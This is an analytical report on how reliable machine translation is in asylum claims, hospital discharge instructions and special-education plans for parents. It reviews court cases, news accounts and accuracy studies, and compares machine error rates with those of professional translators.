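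DH had a recording as a reference standard and a certified translator who was competent to check against it. He had neither for another alleged contradiction, that he had earlier claimed to drive for the police. That answer came from his screening interview, and his lawyers complained that the Home Office did not record such interviews. The Home Office's *Asylum interviews* (2025) contains provisions on recording the main interview. If an app is used at an unrecorded first interview, there is no comparable recording to check its translation against. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that officials may now also rely on AI summaries of the case.

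### One story in four versions

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) made the best-known American case public. A Pashto-speaking woman had told interviewers that she went through a particular event alone, but her written application suggested that others had been with her, and a US court rejected her claim because of the difference. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond who was helping her, went over the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

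The mechanism is plausible, and someone who knew the language had inspected the papers, but the details vary between accounts. An anonymous translator described what sounds like the same case in PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023). Respond has published its own short version, and entry 532 in the AI Incident Database, *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, summarises the Rest of World article.

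| Account | Language | Date given | Who rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of World | Pashto | 2020 | A US court |
| PBS News Hour | Dari | "Recent" in May 2023 | A judge |
| AI Incident Database | Pashto | June 2020 | A US agency |
| Respond Crisis Translation | Not given | Not given | Not given |

These may be two cases with the same error, or one case with some details muddled. The difference matters because so few cases are public. The database entry does not show which is true, since it relies on a single news report and describes the translation error as alleged. The entry also says US Citizenship and Immigration Services deployed the tool, although the news report does not identify who ran the translation.

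Later retellings have added little. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the case to argue that automated translation causes systemic injustice, but offers no new evidence about the case. Readers who find the story in several places could easily mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

To settle what happened, an investigator would need the original statement, the English version, the tool's name and the written reasons for the refusal. In Dari, "I went" and "we went" differ by a single letter, so the original would also show whether the woman or someone typing her statement had made the error. None of this makes Mirkhail's account unlikely. As a professional's testimony about a document, it is good evidence that the error happened but weaker evidence that the error alone caused the refusal.

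### What the other reports contain

Context, a news outlet of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, collected several more examples from Respond in 2023. Translation apps had turned people's names into months of the year, given wrong time frames and mixed up pronouns. A false date can easily create contradictions in a claim, while a name translated as a month may at least look odd enough for an English reader to question it.

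In another case, lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down during an interview and they ran out of time. A test of translation accuracy would probably not have predicted this failure, and an evaluation that scores only completed translations would not count it.

The most detailed account is of a Brazilian man whom Context calls Carlos. He could not read or write, and he spent six months in immigration detention in California. To complete his asylum papers, he spoke Portuguese into a translation app on a tablet. Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him, found wrong names for his city and state, and sentences whose meaning the app had reversed. Zuza thinks these errors led officials to reject his first attempts to secure release. He left detention in May 2020, after they started working together.

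Carlos also had no other way to communicate with officials for months. The app put at least some words on the form, which he would not have had without it, but it was far worse than a Portuguese interpreter, whom the authorities could surely have found. His case is therefore strong evidence against leaving a detained man alone with a translation app, but it doesn't show how often such apps leave people worse off than having no help.

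The reports about CBP One are less detailed. Border authorities used this mobile app to deal with people arriving in the United States, and it offered English, Spanish and, in some cases, Haitian Creole. Leila Lorenzo, Respond's policy director, told PBS News Hour that the organisation had received reports of mistranslations in the Haitian Creole version, which Lorenzo attributed to unreviewed machine translation. Lorenzo gave no example of a mistranslation and did not link any to a refused claim. The app's wording is fixed and public, so a few Haitian Creole speakers could check all of it. An error there would be easier to prove than one in a confidential application, and it could affect everyone who used that version.

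### Forty percent of what?

The figure of 40% appears in this literature with two different meanings. Muhammed Yaseen, a member of Respond Crisis Translation's Afghan team, told Rest of World that "if we rely on machines", at least 40% of decisions on refugees' asylum applications would be incorrect. Respond's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* repeats this as a prediction. But Ariel Koren, Respond's founder, told Context that a translator had estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on.

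The first figure is a forecast of wrong decisions, and the second is a recollection of problems in one person's work. A problem might be a misspelled village name that somebody soon corrected. Neither figure comes with a count of cases, a definition of a problem or a check by a second person.

Even a careful count of that translator's files would not give a rate for all Afghan claims. People often come to a crisis translation service because something has gone wrong, which would raise the figure. But a claimant who never learns why the two accounts differed has no reason to look for a translator, so the worst hidden failures may never reach the service. The true rate could be above or below 40%.

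To produce a useful estimate, researchers would take a random sample of claims and record which documents a machine had translated. Bilingual experts would compare those documents with the originals, and lawyers would read the refusals to see whether an error had affected the reasoning. This would give three rates: the share of translated claims that contain an error, the share in which an official relied on one, and the share in which the decision would have been different without the error. The third rate is the closest to counterfactual harm and the hardest to measure.

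A British case shows that a translation error does not necessarily make a refusal wrongful. An Albanian man submitted police and hospital papers whose English translations said that his attackers wanted to rape him, but the Albanian originals apparently said "kidnap". He learned of the mistake only when the other side's lawyer questioned him about it. In *UI-2023-002423* (2023), the Upper Tribunal accepted that the translations may have been wrong but upheld the refusal because nothing connected the attack with the politician he feared. The judge also held that the man and his lawyers should have had the papers checked. The decision does not specify whether a person or a machine produced the translation.

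Any comparison must also include human error, since the interpreters in DH's case and Kamil's hearing were human. These cases don't show whether humans make errors more or less often than software, but they do show that a human interpreter would not necessarily have produced a correct record.

Published appeals are a skewed sample, because people without good legal representation are the least likely to have a translation error recorded in a published judgment. DH had a lawyer and a certified translation, and IV had a lawyer who objected to the app. Public Law Project's *Cultural Linguistic and Procedural Barriers* (2026) identifies structural disadvantages for people who go through the British system without good legal representation.

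Another weakness of Respond's testimony is that its members compete with the tools they criticise, though they are also among the few people who see both versions of an asylum document. Their reports show that serious errors occur, that claimants often cannot see them, and that translators believe some have led to refusals. It is not possible to tell from these reports how common these problems are, or whether that has changed since 2023, when most of the American reporting appeared.

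Translation has improved since then. In the late-2025 medical test by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, Haitian Creole scored about the same as Spanish for preserved meaning. But the test used polished leaflets, while asylum statements are often handwritten and full of idiom. A document can also score very well on average with one pronoun wrong. Yaseen found that the tools he tried could not translate some Dari words for relatives, or military ranks that mattered to former soldiers' claims.

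### A letter translated with ChatGPT

A British tribunal came across machine translation by accident in *AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which Judge CJ Williams of the First-tier Tribunal decided on 5 October 2026. *AA v SOSHD*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reproduces the relevant paragraphs. The appellant was seeking protection, and a witness known as YR had written a letter confirming that the two had been politically active together in Egypt. The letter described the appellant as a "distinguished" member of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement.

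YR first told the judge that he had written the letter with somebody's help and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed a sentence near the end that offered to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format" or give it "more neutral wording". It looked like a chatbot's offer to its user. When the judge asked about this, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

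Judge Williams called it unfortunate that the tribunal had to spot this when the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter, and that YR had not made a proper witness statement with a signed declaration of truth. But the judge recorded that the opposing representative, Mr Lack, had not asked the tribunal to give the letter less weight because of the AI translation, given that there had been "some human involvement". Mr Lack objected instead that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his involvement.

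The tribunal did not decide how much weight an AI translation deserves, because nobody raised the argument. The case should not be cited as approval of ChatGPT for evidence, or as a warning that tribunals will reject it. It does suggest that having a bilingual person check the translation can greatly weaken an objection, even when that person is the witness's daughter and not a professional.

A chatbot could turn "active member" into "distinguished member" without anyone noticing, which would create the kind of gap between two accounts that Mr Lack described. Nothing in the quoted paragraphs suggests that this happened, and checking the Arabic original would show whether it had. The risk is greater with a general language model than with an older translation tool, because a language model can polish a text as well as translate it. The stray sentence suggested that YR had used AI, but it did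 not show whether the translation was right. If he had deleted it, the tribunal would probably have taken the letter for his daughter's work.

Translating clients' papers this way can also compromise their confidentiality. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Upper Tribunal held that a lawyer who uploads confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. If a client is hiding from a government, a leaked statement could put them in more danger than a poor translation.

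### Who uses the tools, and why

It is easier to document that officials use machine translation than to count how often they do. IV's case confirms its use in one British interview. In February 2023 NRPSI, the British register of public service interpreters, objected in its *Letter to the Home Office* (2023) that the government was encouraging people to use Google Translate or similar tools. The register said that output in languages with little training data can be so bad that professionals would not bother with it, and that errors in languages with more data are rarer but harder to spot. Those errors can include wrong numbers, wrong dates and lost negatives.

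U.S. immigration officers had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting asylum applicants' social media accounts, according to a 2019 ProPublica report cited by Rest of World. Large translation companies that sell machine translation hold contracts with immigration agencies, though this doesn't show that they use it on asylum claims. *Machine Translation at the Border*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian, says that the Department of Homeland Security has promised human translators but does not always provide them. Browning (2026) warns that immigration lawyers, too, can harm clients by filing unchecked AI translations.

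Companies' rules offered limited protection when reporters asked about them in 2023. At the time, OpenAI prohibited the use of ChatGPT for "high-risk government decision-making", including migration and asylum. That wording appeared to restrict officials but not to stop witnesses like YR from translating their own letters. Google told Context that it rigorously tested Translate in all 133 languages it then supported, and that the tool was free.

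The case for using machine translation starts with a shortage of human translators and interpreters. The US had a backlog of 1.6 million asylum applications in December 2022, according to PBS News Hour. Tarjimly, a non-profit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, received four times as many requests for Afghan languages in 2022 as the year before. The US government admits that it struggles to find interpreters for rare and Indigenous languages, and the ACLU of Florida says that applicants often feel pressed to give interviews in a second language they speak badly. American law generally requires people to apply within a year of arriving, so a rough translation now may help someone close to the deadline more than a careful one a month later.

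Translators disagree about how much to use machine translation, though the practical dispute is mostly about who checks the machine's draft and whether that person can be found in time. The Refugee Translation Project in New York uses only human translators, and its co-founder sees little advantage in a machine for anyone who already knows the language. Lorenzo said that Respond does not use machine translation either. Yet Koren, who founded Respond and used to work for Google Translate, accepts that a machine "can be your friend that you use as a helper", provided that the work doesn't end there. Tarjimly's chief operations officer also objects to trusting machine output without human review.

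One British judge found a simple way to check a translated statement at the hearing. In August 2026 a Kurdish man from Turkey appeared without a lawyer, and the judge could not establish whether an interpreter or an online tool had translated his statement. The man could not check the English himself. Solicitors Journal's *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) reports that the court's interpreter read the statement back to him, and that he made one amendment and adopted it as his evidence. The judge still dismissed the appeal because of other inconsistencies in the man's account. Reading a statement back works because the claimant knows what he meant to say, although he depends on the interpreter to read accurately. Doing so before the first decision would help more, because a correction could still prevent a refusal.

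## How often do machine-translated medical instructions contain harmful errors?

The rate of harmful errors depends mainly on the language. In the fullest comparison so far, published in 2025, discharge instructions machine-translated into Spanish had potentially harmful errors in 7% of their sections, the same share as professional translations. For machine translations into Somali, the share was 92%.

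In all the studies below, experts read translations and estimate what a patient might do after reading them. They don't track whether any patients are harmed.

### Early studies, 2019 to 2024

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested Google Translate on 100 sets of instructions, 647 sentences in all, that emergency clinicians had typed for patients. Bilingual translators put the results back into English, and clinicians compared them with the originals. Google Translate had kept the content of 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones. The clinicians thought that 15 of the Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 of the Chinese (8%) could cause significant harm. For example, one patient was supposed to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning stop taking it, until speaking to a kidney doctor, but the Chinese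 translation was an instruction to keep taking it.

Clinicians' typing mistakes caused some of the translation errors. One clinician wrote "low back stain" for "low back strain", which an English reader would easily correct but the machine translated as written. Sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes had about 2.6 times the odds of a wrong translation, in both Spanish and Chinese. Medication instructions were also riskier than average, with 6% of their Spanish translations and 16% of their Chinese translations potentially harmful. But Khoong and colleagues had no human translations of the same notes, so they could not tell whether a professional translator would have done better.

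In 2021, Taira and colleagues tested a wider range of languages. They translated 20 common discharge phrases into seven languages and asked 20 bilingual volunteers from outside health care to explain in English what each phrase meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5% of 400 judgements, ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian. In Armenian, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile". In Chinese, an instruction to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, became an instruction to stop taking soybean. The Armenian figure comes from two people judging the same 20 phrases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

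A team led by Ryan Brewster in Boston compared machine translations of 20 standard instruction sheets on children's illnesses with translations by a professional service (HealthDay, 2024). Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, the two tools' error rates were 33.3% and 23.3%, compared with 8.3% for the professionals.

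### Real instructions, with professionals as the comparator

Standard sheets like these are an easier test than a clinician's own notes. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) therefore used discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families between May 2023 and May 2024. The 34 sets covered a range of diagnoses and were split into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and an AI system each translated every section into Spanish, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

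Other professional translators then scored each section from 1 to 5, without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced it. The same rater scored both versions of a text, but never consecutively. On the severity scale, 1 meant that an error could harm the patient, 2 that it would impair care and 3 that it would delay care. Scores of 4 and 5 meant an unclear effect or none. Martos and colleagues counted errors scored 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. When a rater was unsure of an error's consequences, two pediatricians decided.

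The errors counted as harmful varied widely. An instruction to check the position of a feeding tube before every feed became one about a test tube. "Changes in sensation" after surgery became changes in poetry. The translation of a plan for a child whose symptoms were getting worse left out the sentence about taking rescue medicine.

The table gives the share of sections and of complete documents with at least one clinically impactful error.

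| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Documents, machine | Documents, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Machine translation was clearly worse than professional translation in every language except Spanish. The professional translations also did worse than many hospitals would expect. More than half of the Chinese documents and about a third of the Somali ones contained an error that another professional thought could at least delay care. The raters may have been strict, but they applied the same standard to the machine translations. An evaluator who assumes that human translations are free of error will therefore overstate how much worse machine translation is.

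The system was Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation model from Microsoft, so these results can't show how a leading language model would have performed on the same texts. The hospital's language staff had preferred Translator to a language model after trying both on two instructions per language, and its informatics leaders feared that a language model would invent content.

The hospital also tried to improve the system by giving it professionally translated documents (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese). Staff found that only the Vietnamese translations improved, so the study used the unmodified model for the other languages. The vendor did not offer this option for Somali, the language in which the system most needed improvement.

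Martos and colleagues also tested whether machine translation was non-inferior, with a margin of 0.2 points on the five-point scale. It passed on a measure if the 95% confidence interval for its shortfall in average score stayed below 0.2. In Spanish it passed on severity and on adequacy, which covers accuracy and completeness. It narrowly failed on meaning, where the interval reached exactly 0.20, and was plainly worse on fluency. In the other three languages it failed on every measure.

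A machine can pass on average severity and still make a few severe errors. Suppose a machine matched the professionals on 145 sections but made harmful errors in the other three, lowering their scores from 5 to 1. Its average would fall by only 0.08, the confidence interval for that drop would extend to about 0.17, and the machine would pass. The error counts in the table are therefore more useful than the averages for judging safety.

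Only one translator scored each section, so the study did not measure how often a second would have disagreed. Raters may also sometimes have recognised the machine's style. Each language had its own raters, so comparisons between languages are unreliable, but comparisons within a language are much more reliable. The gap within Somali, 92% against 13%, is too wide for a rater's habits to explain.

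### Errors per sentence and errors per page

Khoong and colleagues' 8% sounds far better than the 88% of Chinese documents in Seattle. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. A patient takes home a whole page, and one bad sentence can be enough to cause harm. The calculation is the same as for the details in an asylum account. If *p* is the chance of a harmful error in one sentence, the share of *n*-sentence pages with at least one is:

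1 − (1 − p)^n

The 100 emergency instructions had 647 sentences, or about 6.5 each. The formula gives about 41% of pages with a harmful error for Chinese, where *p* is 7.7%, and about 14% for Spanish, where *p* is 2.3%. The Spanish results could be reported as "98% of sentences were safe" or "one page in seven was unsafe", and the second is closer to what a hospital needs to know. To get harmful errors down to 1 page in 100, a system could make a harmful error in only about one of every 640 sentences.

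Because errors cluster, the formula can overstate the share of faulty pages. The Seattle study reported both counts, which allows a check of the formula. Its documents averaged 4.4 sections. For the machine's Chinese translations, the formula predicts errors in 96% of documents, and the raters found them in 88%. For its Spanish translations, the formula predicts 26%, close to the actual 24%.

The professionals' Spanish translations fit the formula poorly. The machine and the professionals each made clinically impactful errors in 10 Spanish sections, but the machine's errors were spread over 8 documents and the professionals' over only 4. Twice as many families would therefore have received a document with such an error from the machine. With only 34 documents, this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.22), but it is a reason not to treat the equal per-section rates of 7% as proof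 that the two are equally safe.

Longer documents are also riskier. The Seattle instructions had a median of 243 words, and the longest had 1,177. A hospital that wants to use machine translation could reduce the risk by writing shorter instructions.

### What goes wrong in Amharic and Tigrinya

Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, examined the kinds of error in more detail. They used Google Translate to translate English sentences into Amharic and Tigrinya, 500 in each language. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers rated all 1,000 translations for accuracy and clinical risk, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

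They sorted the errors into six types:

| Type | English | What the translation meant |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terms and procedures | Antibiotic | Insecticide |
| Omission | Strict non-weight bearing | Strict weight bearing |
| Words with several meanings | Masses (lumps) | A collection |
| Word order and tense | You required a transfusion | You will require a transfusion |
| Figurative language | Wean down this medication | Cut off breasts |
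| Units of measurement | 5 pounds | 5 kilograms |

Medical terms accounted for most of the errors with high or life-threatening risk. Omissions were especially dangerous when they removed a "not", a drug name or a whole phrase. In one Amharic example, the instruction to take 500 mg twice a day for seven days was missing the name of the antibiotic.

Some of these errors would be obvious to the patient. A person who reads that she should cut off her breasts will probably ask somebody. But a patient with a broken leg has no reason to doubt an instruction that says "strict weight bearing". A patient who should call the doctor after gaining 5 pounds also has no reason to doubt a sheet that says 5 kilograms, so she may wait until she has gained more than twice as much. If the doctor cannot read Amharic, these two errors are hidden failures. The insecticide error is somewhere in between, because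 a patient who goes home with a box of pills may guess what the sheet meant.

Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotic" into Tigrinya as "insecticide", in both hospital notes and public health pages. Because the error is consistent, translating the text again would not reveal it, and every Tigrinya-speaking patient with an infection could receive the same wrong word. One correction could also fix many documents. Nigatu and colleagues suggest building a dictionary of checked translations of medical terms and using it to train better systems.

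### Why these are not everyday error rates

Nigatu and colleagues judged 46.6% of the translated discharge sentences and 38.5% of the public health sentences inadequate. They deliberately looked for difficult sentences, so these percentages are not estimates of how often sentences on an ordinary discharge sheet are translated inadequately in these languages.

The researchers selected the sentences partly by back-translation, or translating an output back into the original language. In an earlier experiment, this had helped doctors who read no Chinese notice critical errors. The researchers used a computer to measure how similar each back-translated sentence was to the original, then drew sentences from three bands: very different, somewhat different and nearly the same. They also considered how many medical terms each sentence contained, because these terms were often mistranslated in a pilot.

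An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a hospital's sentences fall into the bands as follows:

| Similarity after back-translation | Share of ordinary sentences | Inadequate translations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | 90% | 5% |
| Somewhat different | 8% | 40% |
| Very different | 2% | 80% |

The everyday rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.08 × 40% + 0.02 × 80%, or about 9%. A study that took equal numbers from each band would find 42%. Both figures are correct. The sample with equal numbers is better for discovering kinds of error because it contains far more errors, but an analyst must know how common each band is in ordinary notes to recover the everyday rate from it.

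Nigatu and colleagues' pilot is closer to ordinary use. They used Google Translate to translate 50 randomly chosen sentences from the Boston summaries into five languages. In Arabic, 96% of the translations carried no significant clinical risk, and in Hindi, 80% did not. The Bengali, Amharic and Tigrinya translations all had some life-threatening errors. The sample shows that such errors occur in randomly chosen sentences, but it is too small to measure how often. An error that affects one sentence in 50 would be missing from more than a third of samples that size.

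### Two attempts to fix the input

Hospitals can't retrain Google Translate, so Nigatu and colleagues tried changing its input. In one approach, a language model (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick) reworded each English sentence to make it plainer and less ambiguous. This fixed the unit error, because the model converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kilograms before translation. It also corrected the translation of "adhesion", a band of scar tissue, which had originally been translated as glue. But the model sometimes added facts. For example, it changed "stump" to the remaining part of the patient's hand, although the original did not specify which limb.

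The other remedy, called pivoting, was to translate the English into Arabic and then from Arabic into Amharic or Tigrinya. Arabic is related to both languages and has much more text online. Pivoting helped with ambiguous words. For example, the system had originally translated an illness "progressing" over the week as improving, and going through Arabic corrected this. Pivoting could not help with medical terms that the system couldn't translate into the final language, so it still translated the antibiotic as an insecticide in Tigrinya.

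Both remedies produced more error-free translations. In the discharge sentences, rewording cut high-risk errors in Amharic by 3.6 percentage points, and pivoting cut them in Tigrinya by 6.8. Life-threatening errors became rarer but did not disappear in either language. Nigatu and colleagues concluded that such remedies do not work well enough when the underlying system is poor. The remedies could also make errors harder to notice, since a clear, confident translation can still tell someone to take insecticide.

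### Newer models

Machine translation of medical instructions has improved for widely spoken languages. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (2025), Kong, Fernandez and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90% of Spanish and Chinese sentences accurately, with weaker results in Russian, and the potential for clinical harm was 6% or less. In an earlier conference abstract from the same group, *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate* (Khoong), Chinese accuracy was 94.6% for OpenAI's GPT and 89.5% for Google Translate. Google Translate's Chinese accuracy was 81% in the 2019 study, which used different notes.

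The strongest evidence in favour of machine translation is *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a conference abstract from May. The study took 53 real instructions at random, spelling mistakes included, and had each translated into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese by Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and professional medical interpreters. Blinded interpreters scored all 477 translations. Both tools were non-inferior to the professionals on adequacy, meaning and severity in all three languages, and the raters often mistook machine translations for professional ones. Clinically significant errors were not significantly more frequent in the machine translations.

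The non-inferiority margin in this study was 0.5 points, two and a half times the margin in Seattle. In a simple paired comparison of 53 documents, a machine could turn three of them from perfect to harmful and still pass. But the wider margin doesn't explain the disagreement over Chinese. The Seattle machine fell short on Chinese by about 0.9 points on fluency, meaning and severity, so it would have failed at 0.5 as well. The systems, notes and raters were all different. The human baseline also differed, since interpreters work mainly with speech and are not necessarily trained to translate documents. If that made the baseline weaker, the machines would look better by comparison.

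Two smaller studies from 2026 had no human translations to compare with. Carreras Tartak tested how well Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, translated 100 real emergency instructions into Spanish. Four bilingual reviewers flagged only one translation, over the Spanish term for "concussion", and then agreed that it was acceptable. With a sample of 100, the true rate of unacceptable translations could still be as high as about 3%.

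In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, translators found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese translations, and none in the Vietnamese translations from any of the three tools. But the study used only four short instructions. A tool that made a harmful error in half of all instructions would still translate four without a harmful error about 6% of the time.

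Much less is known about newer models in languages with little online text. ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 both date from 2024, and much stronger models have followed. Anyaegbuna and colleagues reported encouraging scores for late-2025 models in Tagalog and Haitian Creole, but their evaluation had no bilingual raters. Automatic scores can miss the errors that matter most. Lammert (2026), in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, describes a University of Colorado study in which automatic scores often failed to detect wrong medication instructions, omitted warnings about when to return, and mistakes with negation. Yanjun Gao, one of the researchers, pointed out that "do not take with food" shares most of its words with "take with food" and may therefore score acceptably.

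### Letting a professional correct the draft

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, tested having a professional translator correct a draft by ChatGPT-4o, a compromise between machine and human translation that some hospitals already use. They compared it with ChatGPT-4o alone and a professional alone on 20 short passages from real discharge instructions at a children's hospital. The languages were Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali and Spanish. Forty-two people, including clinicians, professional linguists and family caregivers, rated the translations without knowing how each had been made.

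ChatGPT-4o alone matched the professional translators in Spanish and Bengali and did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, its overall quality averaged 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the professionals and 3.9 for corrected ChatGPT-4o drafts. In all six languages, the corrected drafts were at least as good overall as purely human translations. Raters preferred the corrected drafts 46.5% of the time and the purely human translations 28.4% of the time. Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch.

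ChatGPT-4o's Somali drafts were poor, yet editors spent only 3.9 minutes on each, compared with 11.2 minutes for each Armenian draft. Raters scored the edited Somali translations fairly high on adequacy and fluency, but below the professional translations. The editors may have trusted the drafts too much, though the study wasn't designed to test this and different people edited each language. A hospital that introduces such a system should still check whether its editors are finding the errors. The ratings also don't measure how many harmful errors remained after editing.

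### What American law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act often requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations. Martos and colleagues quote the rule as requiring review "when accuracy is essential", when the source contains "complex, nonliteral or technical language", or when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care. Discharge instructions about medicines or warning signs nearly always meet at least one of these conditions, and usually all three.

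The rule lets a hospital draft the translation by machine. Brewster and colleagues think fully automatic translation might also be allowed for low-risk matters such as scheduling an appointment, if the language meets strict performance standards. The requirement appears to remain in force, since *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, from April 2026, and Haynes's account from the same year both cite it as current law.

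The evidence supports the rule most strongly for languages such as Somali, where the Seattle machine made clinically impactful errors in nearly every document. Hospitals are also least likely to have translators for these languages. Martos and colleagues note that a translation might arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more commonly takes several days. Review is easiest to arrange for Spanish, but it may now prevent fewer errors in that language.

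Translation itself accounts for little of that delay. Brewster's passages averaged 75 words. If the time grows in proportion to length, a typical 243-word Seattle document would take about 55 minutes to translate from scratch, or 23 minutes to correct from a draft. The rest of the delay is spent finding a translator and waiting in the queue. A hospital can shorten this wait for common languages by having a translator on call. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* sets out steps for hospital leaders to bring language models into this process.

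A hospital can also do much of the review before any patient arrives. Of the 34 instructions in the Seattle study, 27 consisted entirely of template text that clinicians reuse across patients. A qualified translator could check each template once, even in Somali or Tigrinya, and the hospital could then print it at any hour. Only the personal parts, such as a changed dose, would still need review at discharge.

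When nobody can review those parts in time, Taira and colleagues advise giving the patient the English page, having a certified interpreter go through it aloud, and asking the patient to explain it back. Jue also recommends going over the page with the patient through a phone or video interpreter. This avoids a printed mistranslation, but the patient still can't read the page she takes home and has to remember the conversation. Khoong and colleagues suggested in 2019 that clinicians give patients the machine translation together with the English and a warning that the translation may contain errors. Under the current rule, a warning does not replace a translator's review.

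If no interpreter is available either, as happened to some patients at Contra Costa Health, the hospital has no good option. Giving the patient an unreviewed translation breaks the rule on machine translation, and sending her home with only English instructions denies her the language help the law also requires. Error rates can help the hospital choose, but nobody has published any for Khmu and many other languages.

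## What happens when schools translate for parents by machine?

In American schools, every child who qualifies for special education has an individualized education program (IEP). The school gives parents this document, which resembles a discharge sheet but stays in force much longer. It describes what the child can do now, sets goals, and lists the services, accommodations and placement the school will provide. Staff and parents discuss it at a meeting, and the school updates it every year or when the child's needs change. In California, parents must agree to the plan before the school can carry it out, according to LAist's *New law moves toward better translation of special ed documents*.

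The best-documented failures so far are human ones, in which schools gave parents no translation or gave it months late. Many districts now also use machine translation, but the public evidence about its quality is mostly teachers' impressions.

### How a wrong phrase can last a year

Suppose a school agrees to give a boy speech therapy twice a week. His mother reads only Somali, and in the machine translation she takes home, "twice a week" has become "every two weeks". She thinks this is too little, but she signs because she doesn't want to lose the therapy. The therapist has too many pupils and comes every two weeks. The mother checks the visits against her copy, and they match. The teachers can't read Somali, so they don't know that she expects fewer sessions than the school agreed to. Over a 36-week school year, the boy gets 18 sessions instead of 72.

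Nothing in this invented case would alarm anyone. A wrong dose can make a patient ill within days, but a child may learn slowly for many reasons. The team might not revisit the wording until the next annual meeting, and even then it would probably start from the English plan, which was correct.

The error matters because parents are often the ones who notice that a school isn't delivering what it promised. The Hechinger Report described Mireya Barrera, a Spanish-speaking mother in Washington State who spent years in special education meetings without an interpreter. When her son Ian was in kindergarten, his team concluded that he needed a full-time classroom aide, but he didn't get one until third grade. According to the version of the article published by Colorín Colorado, Barrera used Google Translate and other parents' help to write emails asking why. She could complain because she knew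 what the team had concluded, whereas the mother in the invented case has a written plan in her own language and would have no reason to write.

A mistranslation can also undermine a parent's consent. If "will attend a separate class" becomes "may attend", she might agree to a move she would have refused. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Qualified Interpreting and Translation Requirements* (2023) states that parents need not sign both the English and the translated forms, so a parent can read one version and sign the other.

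### Parents who signed what they could not read

Three California disputes show what happens without any translation. The California Office of Administrative Hearings, which decides disputes between parents and school districts, heard one of them, against Bellflower Unified School District, in May 2017. Parent Advocacy Portal's *Bellflower USD Failed Spanish-Speaking Family by Denying Assessments, Translations, and Related Services* summarises the facts. On the last day of the school year, a school psychologist phoned the mother in English, without an interpreter, and offered her child a place in a special day class. The district recorded the call as a formal IEP meeting. The mother signed the resulting amendment but never received it in Spanish. The judge found several serious failings.

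In Oakland, a mother sent back her son's 2014 special education plan (IEP) with a handwritten note in Spanish saying she didn't understand it. According to Parent Advocacy Portal's *Oakland Denied FAPE by Failing to Translate IEPs*, the district confronted her informally instead of offering a translation. (FAPE is the "free appropriate public education" that disabled children are entitled to under federal law.) Without a translation, she could not check her son's goals between meetings or prepare questions for the next one.

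The third family spoke Romanian, and their child has Down's syndrome. Parent Advocacy Portal's *District Loses* describes a 27-page assessment report that the school sent home in English on the afternoon before a 7:30 a.m. meeting. The district provided no interpreter at three meetings in 2013 and 2014. According to the meeting notes, the parent asked few or no questions at those three, but many at a fourth meeting that had an interpreter. The judge at the California Office of Administrative Hearings found the contrast telling. One interpreted meeting is a small sample, but a school could easily count parents' questions and look into meetings where there were none.

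In all three disputes the districts failed to provide a translation, so the rulings are not evidence that machines translate badly. But machine translation could change the problem. The Oakland mother knew she didn't understand the plan, and her note proved it. If the district had given her a fluent machine translation in Spanish with the wrong goals, she would probably not have written the note, and a judge would have had much less evidence.

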